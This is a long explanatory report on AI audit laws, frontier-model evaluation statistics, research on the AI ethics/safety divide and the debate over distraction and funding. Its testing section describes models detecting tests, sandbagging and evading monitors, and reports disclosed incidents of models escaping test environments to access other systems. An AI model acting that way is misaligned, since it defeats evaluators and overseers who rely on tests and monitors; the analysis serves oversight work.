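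From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier AI developers to hire and pay an auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that hopes to be rehired still has a reason not to upset its client. A draft federal bill would go further by requiring the government to license and oversee such auditors, though developers would still hire them, according to DLA Piper (2026).

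Illinois has also addressed some of the problems with evidence. Latham & Watkins report that the auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. This would prevent the loss of old audits that occurred in New York when new ones replaced them. The summaries in developers' transparency reports must also be machine-readable, whereas Gerchick and colleagues had to copy some of New York's tables by hand.

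The biggest weakness of SB 315 is the standard that auditors apply. As the law firm Akerman explains, auditors check whether developers follow their own stated protocols, and the state doesn't judge which models are good or bad. A developer that promises little can therefore pass easily. Illinois's law is weaker in this respect than New York City's, which at least specifies the quantity that auditors must report.

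Auditors in Illinois must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Accountants have had a long time to develop such standards for company finances, but there is much less agreement on how to audit a frontier model.

California is trying to settle who is competent to audit AI. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating auditors as "independent verification organizations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also develop suspension procedures that take account of conflicts of interest and misleading reports. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards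 for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported.

Nobody has to hire these auditors. The main legal incentive is that a court can treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, when someone sues over harm from an AI system. A more ambitious earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission to publish standards for assessing the systems themselves, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The signed law instead has the agency consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Illinois's first compulsory audits could begin at about the same time as California finishes defining a qualified auditor.

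The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and to have an internal team check them, an external auditor or evaluator assess whether they work, and a board committee oversee it all, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

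The accord's auditors check whether safeguards work, which is a better test than the Illinois audit of whether a company follows its own framework, because a company can follow its framework perfectly and still have safeguards that fail. But the Illinois audit is required by law, while a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. The signatories say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A law requiring the accord's kind of audit would be stronger than either.

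### What a thousand clean tests can show

An auditor with full access and no conflict of interest may need only a moderate amount of data to measure bias in a hiring tool. In the example with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the ratio was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.61 to 0.73. The whole interval is below the benchmark of 0.8, so 2,000 complete records are enough to show that the tool doesn't meet it.

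Now suppose an evaluator runs a frontier model 1,000 times on tasks where it could break into another computer system, and it never does. Let *p* be the chance of a break-in on each run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no break-ins at all is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003

If a model completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, the evaluator still can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 break-ins in a million uses. An error of 0.3 percentage points in a selection rate would hardly matter in a bias audit. After *n* runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

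Even that bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. People will use the model in ways the evaluator didn't think of, and some will try to get around its safeguards, so evaluators also deliberately look for failures. One successful attack proves that the model can fail, but an unsuccessful search doesn't provide a failure rate.

A frontier model may also behave differently when it detects a test, whereas an ordinary hiring tool gives an applicant the same score whether or not an auditor is involved. Suppose the model recognised 900 of the 1,000 runs as tests and always behaved well in those. Only the other 100 runs would be informative, and the upper bound would rise to about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses. If it had recognised all 1,000, even a million more tests of the same kind would provide no evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test. The evaluator wouldn't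 know how many tests the model had recognised, so they couldn't correct the bound.

Models can also hide their capabilities. In the 2025 exercise that Kocher and colleagues cite, auditors mostly misjudged which models were underperforming on purpose. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model is incapable of a dangerous task just because it fails.

The statistics of bias audits are more useful for checking a company's controls than for checking the model. Suppose the company has a monitor meant to stop break-ins. An evaluator can write 1,000 break-in attempts, feed them to the monitor and count the misses, which may be common enough to measure. If the monitor misses 10, its estimated miss rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. At that rate, if the model attempted 3,000 break-ins in a million uses, about 30 would get through.

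This calculation assumes that the monitor catches real attempts as reliably as planted ones. A model with information about the monitor might make only the attempts that the monitor misses. The test is still much more practical than three million clean runs, and it would suit the auditors described in the White House accord, whose job is to check whether controls work.

### Reports of real failures

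Tests before release will miss some rare failures, because a fault that doesn't appear in a thousand tests can appear in a million real uses. Developers and regulators therefore also need reports of failures that happen after release or inside the company. Public databases of AI incidents already collect cases of both discrimination and dangerous behaviour, but they only include failures that somebody notices and reports.

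Companies have disclosed some serious cases themselves. Infosecurity Magazine counts four reports in which Anthropic said Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. These reports are useful because they show failures that the companies' precautions did not prevent. They can't show how common such failures are, because outsiders don't know how many incidents companies missed or chose not to publish.

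New York's experience shows the risk of relying on complaints. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know how a tool scored them or anyone else. Employees of a frontier developer are better placed to raise concerns because they may see test results and records of what a model did. Illinois requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern and quarterly summaries for directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Employees may also use a hotline run by the state attorney general. Regulators could test that hotline as the comptroller tested New York's, by calling with invented reports and checking whether the reports reach someone who can investigate.

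## How far do the two fields share researchers, venues and public bodies?

Auditors of hiring software and auditors of frontier models share several problems, such as clients who control the evidence. They could learn from each other more easily if they wrote papers together, went to the same conferences or worked for the same agency. Counts of published papers suggest that people in AI ethics and AI safety mostly work apart, although some of the best-known counts exaggerate the gap. Governments have recently separated the two subjects further.

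### Who writes papers with whom

The most quoted figure comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. In it, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety or "algorithmic bias" for ethics, then used a language model to remove papers that weren't mainly about either field, which left 6,442.

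Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined two people in the same field, in a network of 4,564 authors that left out anyone with only one paper. They labelled a paper pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They labelled authors the same way, using all of each author's papers.

But the figure is hard to interpret because 51% of these authors were mixed. A joint paper's keywords count towards both authors' labels, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written any of these papers together. The 17% of ties that cross between fields must therefore involve mixed authors, whom the researchers apparently assigned to one side.

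The figures for each field fit this reading. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their ties with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with others in ethics. So for every 100 ties between two safety researchers, there would be about 77 between two ethics researchers and 36 between the fields. That puts 177 of 213 ties, or 83.1%, within a field and leaves none for a mixed group.

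If these people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about half of the ties would have been within one field, compared with the actual 83.1%. Part of that gap is automatic, because a shared paper pushes both authors' labels in the same direction. Roytburg and Miller's significance test, which shuffles the labels at random, doesn't correct for this. They describe the result as four in five collaborations being between people who work exclusively on one field, but it would be more accurate to say that most collaborators lean toward the same field. We also can't tell from the 51% how many people work in both fields, because the safety list includes words as general as "testing" and "validation".

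Roytburg and Miller also conclude that a few people connect the two fields. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that 88.1% of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. (In their abstract they describe the 5% as papers, but their results count authors.) With the safety and ethics labels randomly shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific authors connect almost everyone in the network, whatever their field, so the 88.1% is weak evidence that the link between ethics and safety is especially fragile.

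Researchers in the two fields are also closer to each other in the co-authorship network than the word "schism" suggests. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, 16.9% of pairs from different fields and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be within five links of a randomly chosen safety researcher than of another randomly chosen ethics researcher.

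### Where they publish

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) tested Roytburg and Miller's labels by having another language model classify 4,317 of the same papers. The new labels matched 81.1% of the ethics labels but only 27.3% of the safety labels. Silva and Oduro defined safety more narrowly, as work on highly capable systems, so the model reclassified most of the remaining safety papers as general machine learning or as research on the reliability of ordinary models. We therefore can't learn much from the 83.1% figure about the distance between people who study bias and people who study loss of control.

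Silva and Oduro also made their own count of 69,290 papers at ten conferences. Safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics, which was at 6.0%. The three conferences devoted to ethics and society published 63 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 2.9%. They published 2.5% of all the papers, so safety papers appeared there about as often as one would expect by chance. Two-thirds of ethics papers appeared at the general conferences. The fields therefore mostly share venues, but their researchers may have little contact there. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted 5,286 papers in 2025, so a researcher from one field could easily attend without coming across the other.

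The papers differ more than the venues. In Silva and Oduro's count, 77.8% of ethics abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 11.3% of safety abstracts. Eight safety abstracts mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Part of this gap comes from the study's definitions, which put most work on social bias in the ethics category. Silva and Oduro therefore also examined the language of all 254 papers that focused on race, in either field. Only three used safety vocabulary to describe racial harm.

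Long-term safety topics were also rare. Only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or controlling AI systems. Counts of conference papers leave out preprints and blog posts, where safety researchers often publish.

### Four ways of treating the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included some of that work. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, some of them preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They wanted to know how each paper treated the other field, so they scored it from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how far a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. Integration is how far it combines their ideas in one framework. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, which gives four combinations, or modes:

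| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

In compartmentalized coexistence, authors present both fields' concerns side by side without discussing where they conflict. For example, two teams might divide a project so that one handles fairness and the other alignment. In critical bridging, authors discuss the disagreements and develop something that serves both fields. In radical confrontation, authors reject the other field's framing. Some ethics researchers, for example, argue that worries about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack.

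A language model, GPT-6 Luna, assigned the scores. To check them, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 that it had labelled disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if persuaded. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures aren't an independent check because the model's reasons had influenced the revised scores.

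The finding that 95.4% of papers are disengaged would still broadly hold despite a fair number of errors, but the counts for the three rare modes are much less reliable. Even if the model had been right about all 100 disengaged papers in the check, it could still have been wrong about 3% of the rest of the disengaged papers. That would be about 100 papers, and the rare modes contain only 163 in total.

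The word "disengagement" also sounds more hostile than it needs to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but a low score could also mean there was no reason to raise them. About 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers refer to the other field, usually in passing. Borrowing a method, as Karvonen and Marks did from research on chatbot refusals, doesn't require discussing the tensions.

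### Where the topics meet

The two fields work on several of the same problems but usually approach them differently. In interpretability, ethics researchers tend to ask whether a rejected applicant gets an explanation they can act on, while safety researchers more often look for the mechanism inside the model. In governance, ethics researchers concentrate on who is liable for harm, while safety researchers concentrate on whether systems stay reliable from development to use.

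The most promising shared problem may be what an evaluation can prove. Among the 163 papers in the rare modes, about three-quarters of those from each field dealt with this theme. According to one ethics paper, many benchmarks don't define what they claim to measure. A tool for detecting whether a model represents a sentence as true may instead detect whether the sentence contains a negation, according to a safety paper. Both concerns are about proxies, and researchers in either field can share them without accepting the other field's view of which risks matter most.

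The two fields also meet in value learning, which is more contentious. Reward modelling, which trains a system to predict what people prefer, appears in 25% of bridging papers and 38% of confrontational ones, but only 10% of disengaged papers. Authors who bridge the fields use such methods to study whose values a system should follow. Their critics doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target, an understandable worry given the dispute over COMPAS.

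None of the 59 bridging papers addresses adversarial robustness, a system's ability to withstand deliberate attempts to make it fail. About 20% of disengaged papers do, and at that rate about 12 of the 59 would too. People who write about both fields prefer questions about values and governance to engineering. This leaves a gap in research on how safeguards interact, such as when a filter for toxic language works against a minority group.

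### What keeps people apart

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) exists partly to bring researchers from the two fields together, and its annual conference attracts researchers from universities, companies, nonprofits and governments. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. Of the 93 surveyed, 77 identified with more than one research area. Most of the participants were recruited through the 2026 IASEAI conference, so they are probably more open to other disciplines than most researchers.

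Even in this group, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than those who worked on governance or on AI's social effects. They also saw less benefit in research on human subjects, such as interviews or trials with users. Some of their objections were about the quality of existing trials, which interviewees criticised for poor controls and vague definitions of things like trust in AI.

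Cost is also an obstacle to human studies. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000, while another lost a grant and had to abandon a study of how people work with AI, which would have cost about $300,000. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies partly because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "'woman' research". These obstacles are not disagreements about which risks matter, but their effect is visible in published work. Only 1.1% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count included a human study, compared with 10.5% of the ethics papers.

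IASEAI hasn't yet bridged the divide between the two fields. One interviewee thought safety groups still dominated because they had "money and presence", and another said the attempts to bridge the fields "didn't quite work this year". Roytburg and Miller point out that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. These are a few people's impressions of a young organisation, but they suggest that sharing a conference isn't enough to bring the fields together.

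### Governments drop fairness and keep security

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a remit that ran from bias and misinformation to humans losing control of AI. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair said it had focused on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure from the original one. Both accounts could be right if the institute had never done much work on bias.

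The institute kept part of the long-term agenda and took on some present-day crimes, while discrimination fell outside its focus. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute's new name reflected risks such as biological weapons and cyber-attacks, but also fraud and child sexual abuse, which already harm people. A ministerial statement of the same date (Parallel Parliament, 2025) added that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

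Critics objected to the agency's emphasis on security as well as to its dropping the focus on bias in AI. LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* (2025) reported fears that the government was moving from safety to national security. The AI Now Institute, a research group, warned in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* that using frontier models in defence could itself threaten national security, because the models have cyber vulnerabilities. Many safety researchers would share that worry.

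The United States dropped the language of both fields. In March 2025 Wired reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to outside scientists working with its AI Safety Institute. The new instructions asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which still covered cyber and biological risks. Both countries therefore kept some of the safety agenda as security work but dropped fairness.

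Companies have made a similar distinction in the frameworks that define which risks trigger extra safeguards. According to Silva and Oduro, most of these frameworks have no threshold for discrimination. Nvidia's is an exception. It covers large-scale unlawful discrimination and refers such cases to an independent ethics committee. The AI company Cohere includes discriminatory outcomes among the harms of ordinary use.

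Encode, an advocacy group led by young people, moved the other way, though one group doesn't establish a trend. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 as Encode Justice, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments of the same general kind as COMPAS. The group later co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which became law in 2025.

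### The case for staying separate

Closer ties between the fields would have drawbacks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think that merging the communities may be undesirable, because separate groups can follow different lines of inquiry without weakening them to reach agreement. Interviewing rejected applicants and searching a model for hidden goals require different training and standards of evidence. If one group's method fails, the other's may still work. Confrontation between the groups can also be useful, because outsiders are more likely to question assumptions that everyone inside a field shares.

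A more serious danger is that safety will absorb ethics. Safety is growing faster and, by some accounts, has more money, so a merged field might keep the word "ethics" but lose much of the ethics work. Silva and Oduro, who are strongly critical of AI safety, warn against reading their results as a reason to absorb research on race into safety on safety's existing terms. *Studying People to Study AI* describes a similar risk, "human-washing", in which researchers add a few human participants to make a study look well grounded but don't design it to answer the research question.

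The British institute shows one risk of a joint body, because its original remit covered both agendas and ministers dropped one when their priorities changed. An agency with its own legal duty to deal with discrimination would probably have been harder to redirect. This is a good argument for separate mandates and budgets, but not for avoiding joint projects. For example, a safety researcher and an ethics researcher could study what a benchmark really measures without either adopting the other's priorities or giving up their own funding.

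## Does attention to one agenda take from the other?

AI ethics and AI safety compete for attention, money and political support even though they have separate institutions. The distraction argument is the claim that attention to one agenda takes these from the other. The editors of *Nature* made a version of this argument in 2023 when they urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts.

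The strongest form of the argument is that attention is limited. A parliamentary committee has time for only a few hearings on AI, and a newspaper has room for only a few stories. Human extinction is a more dramatic subject than a biased hiring tool, so it tends to get the hearing or the story. AI companies may welcome this, because rules for systems that don't exist yet cost them little today. Discrimination can then continue even if every member of the committee would condemn it if asked.

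A focus on present harms can also draw attention away from long-term risks. Present harms have visible victims and familiar remedies, so a government can pass a law against deepfakes, announce that it has dealt with AI, and put off work on systems that have not yet hurt anyone.

Both versions combine claims about public concern, media coverage, money, talent and political will. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a survey of the public can't show where a foundation's grants would otherwise have gone.

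### Public concern

The best evidence is about public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, conducted between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across topics. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

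The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value is corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
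| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm but mostly did not make them less worried about present harms. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in Study 3, where the unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 for the change. This makes a large fall unlikely, at least among Americans. Every group in Study 3 also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

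Some readers think this settles the whole dispute. The commentary *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* calls it "simply" untrue that existential risks distract from immediate harms. Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

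Her caution is sensible, because participants could give both kinds of harm a ten, whereas a legislator with limited time has to choose between them. The experiments also don't reproduce how one news story can displace another. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about bias, and its readers then never learn about the bias. Five headlines also can't show the effects of years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, similarly concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

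### Media coverage

Some safety researchers have accepted part of the argument about the media. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, published by the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2018) asked whether the two agendas compete for media attention, funding or talent. She thought they might compete for media attention, and she was willing to give up the long-term agenda's share. In her view, most articles about advanced AI were alarmist and had led researchers to dismiss the real arguments. She would have been "very happy" if journalists had stopped writing about superintelligence and covered today's systems instead.

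Journalists gave existential risk more attention in 2023, but that didn't obviously take attention away from AI ethics. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites Google search trends in which interest in AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute.) Search trends are weak evidence, though, because ChatGPT increased interest in almost everything to do with AI.

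Suppose a newspaper published 100 stories about AI each month before ChatGPT's release, 40 of them about bias, and 300 each month afterwards, 60 of them about bias. Coverage of bias grew by half, but its share of AI stories fell from 40% to 20%. A safety researcher could cite the growth to show that bias gets more coverage than before, while an ethics researcher could point to the smaller share as evidence that it is being crowded out. To decide between them, we would need to know how many stories about bias the newspaper would have run if nobody had mentioned extinction.

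### Money

Krakovna described funding for long-term AI safety and present-day AI ethics as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". She argued that donors to long-term safety, such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk, were unlikely to fund work that had no bearing on advanced systems, so their grants took no money away from research on bias.

Funding for both agendas has grown since. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main philanthropic funders of AI safety, including Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

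| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| All 13 funders on the list | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

The totals are rough because many of the list entries they add up are best guesses, some money appears twice, and Coefficient Giving's billion covers catastrophic risks in general. Still, spending seems to be growing very fast.

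On the other side, ten foundations including Ford and MacArthur promised $500 million over five years in October 2025, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The money is for work on AI and democracy, education, culture, jobs and security. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes the aim as reducing developers' control over the technology. The pledge averages $100 million a year, a small fraction of what safety funders expect to give in 2026. But it is only one programme, and the figure excludes universities, government grants and the foundations' other spending on AI.

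A large funding gap between the two fields doesn't show that one is taking money from the other. Some donors would have to have moved from ethics to safety, and there is little sign that they have. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had funded AI safety for a long time. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple who provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, have given the largest share of their donations to global health, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. If they had never taken an interest in AI safety, malaria programmes would probably have been likelier to get the money than research on hiring software.

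Krakovna's claim is less accurate for some newer donors. In 2026 the Hewlett Foundation announced $10 million in grants for the security of emerging technologies. Its *Philanthropy Must Bridge AI Governance Gap Between Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026) lists the recipients, including the AI Now Institute, which works mostly on present harms, and Sentinel Bio, which works on biological risks. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers both model safety and AI's effects on young people. A programme officer who funds both agendas from one budget has to choose between them, and so does a public body, which Krakovna didn't discuss.

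### Talent

Krakovna also thought that safety was too small a field to cause a "brain drain", and that it attracted different people. Someone who cares most about social justice would choose to work on algorithmic bias, and someone who cares most about the distant future would choose superintelligence.

Safety is no longer a small field, and by 2025 it had overtaken ethics in Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers. Safety funders also fund recruitment specifically. Coefficient Giving, for example, supports training programmes, mentoring and career advice. A graduate student with no strong preference between fairness and interpretability could reasonably choose interpretability because of this funding.

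Krakovna's point about motivation may still be right for people with firm commitments. We can't tell from publication counts, because they don't show what safety researchers would otherwise have done. Asking recent recruits which other jobs they considered would be a better test, and an inexpensive one.

### Political will

Swoboda and colleagues set out a political version of the argument, in which talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. It supposedly does this by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates while they lobby to regulate themselves, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to write bills about future systems.

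Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of these links. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. Executives were already powerful, and companies in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played down risks. As for politicians, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks.

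These examples show that present harms stayed on the agenda while existential risk was in the news, so existential risk didn't crowd them out entirely. Present harms may still have received less attention than they would have otherwise. The examples are also dated, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and Newsom signed SB 53, a law on frontier models, later that year. California's 2024 bills fit at least as well with the reverse argument, that attention to present harms takes from long-term risk, because the bills on present harms became law and the one on long-term risk was vetoed. But Newsom's reasons included the burden on AI companies, so the deepfake laws probably didn't cause the veto.

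Britain's decision to drop bias from its AI institute's work is a clearer case of present harms losing official attention. That attention seems more likely to have gone to national security than to existential risk, because American officials dropped the language of safety as well as fairness at about the same time, while both governments kept their security work.

*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that supporters of AI safety have recently started to spend heavily on elections. One of their groups, Public First Action, has received $20 million from Anthropic, which specified that the money must not influence federal elections. The group has also passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to political committees, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. The group lists "Accountability and Transparency"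 as its top issue on AI, and its Democratic affiliate is called Jobs and Democracy, both of which could easily be slogans of an AI ethics group.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization*, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups, which have a stake in how people campaign. If the findings are right, safety campaigners who want votes will talk about present harms. That could help both agendas, or it could leave work on long-term risks with funding but no public support.

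### When a sound assessment does political harm

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, has a different complaint. In its position paper, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say they take long-term risks seriously. They object to a way of reasoning, common among longtermists, in which the far future outweighs everything else. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and a trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. The project then saves a million lives in expectation:

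10⁻⁶ × 10¹² = 10⁶

If we assume a larger future population, the same project can outweigh any benefit to people alive today. Loi and colleagues reply that such probabilities are personal judgements about unprecedented events, and that rights and dignity can't be converted into numbers of lives. They also think the method neglects slower routes to disaster, such as human rights violations that could weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against any serious threat.

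This is a good objection to anyone who ranks all problems by that formula. It is weaker against people who expect dangerous systems within a decade, because they can worry about loss of control for the sake of people already alive.

Loi and colleagues also argue that distant risks suit AI companies, because profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. A company can therefore look responsible by funding safety research while avoiding answering for the harm its products do now. Swoboda and colleagues think this strategy would be risky, since frightened politicians tend to regulate more. Concern about catastrophe has already led Illinois to make the largest frontier developers pay for yearly audits.

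The charge about influence is harder to answer. Loi and colleagues describe how a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Much of the money also depends on the industry. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of safety funding depends on two stock-market listings. This gives the donors a financial interest in companies they want to restrain, though it doesn't make them insincere.

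Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, separate these complaints by distinguishing the assessment of a risk from its politics. Assessment covers how likely an event is and how bad it would be. They tentatively rate extinction as unlikely but extremely severe, and bias as almost certain but less severe. A well-run chemical company plans for both a spill next month and the end of its business model, and Sætra and Danaher see no reason why a society couldn't plan for both near-term and long-term AI risks. The politics of a risk concerns who gains when people talk about it and which other topics they stop discussing.

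An accurate risk assessment can still do harm when it is used politically. For example, a company might correctly warn legislators that its future models could escape control. It proposes strict licences for those models and, in return, asks the legislators to drop a bill that would let rejected job applicants challenge an automated decision. If they agree, the applicants lose that remedy. Even if the company's motive is bad, its warning is still correct, because the models would be just as dangerous if it had said nothing.

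The distraction argument can itself be used this way. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding for AI safety, for promoting "doom". Critics say the attack distracts from growing public concern about AI.

Sætra and Danaher expect some critics to refuse to discuss probabilities with people whose motives they distrust. But those critics and the legislators in the example could accept the licences and keep the bill for job applicants without agreeing on the odds of extinction.

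## Are present problems a reason to put off long-term work?

The deferral argument is that long-term work should wait until people have dealt with present problems or understand future systems better. Someone can accept this and still think that the two agendas need not compete for attention, so survey evidence on whether one worry crowds out another is barely relevant to it.

People argue for putting off long-term work for four reasons. They may think that the danger is too remote, that future systems will differ too much for present work to apply, that people harmed now have the stronger claim, or that narrow problems are easier and should come first. These reasons are independent, so a good answer to one may not answer the others.

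### Overpopulation on Mars

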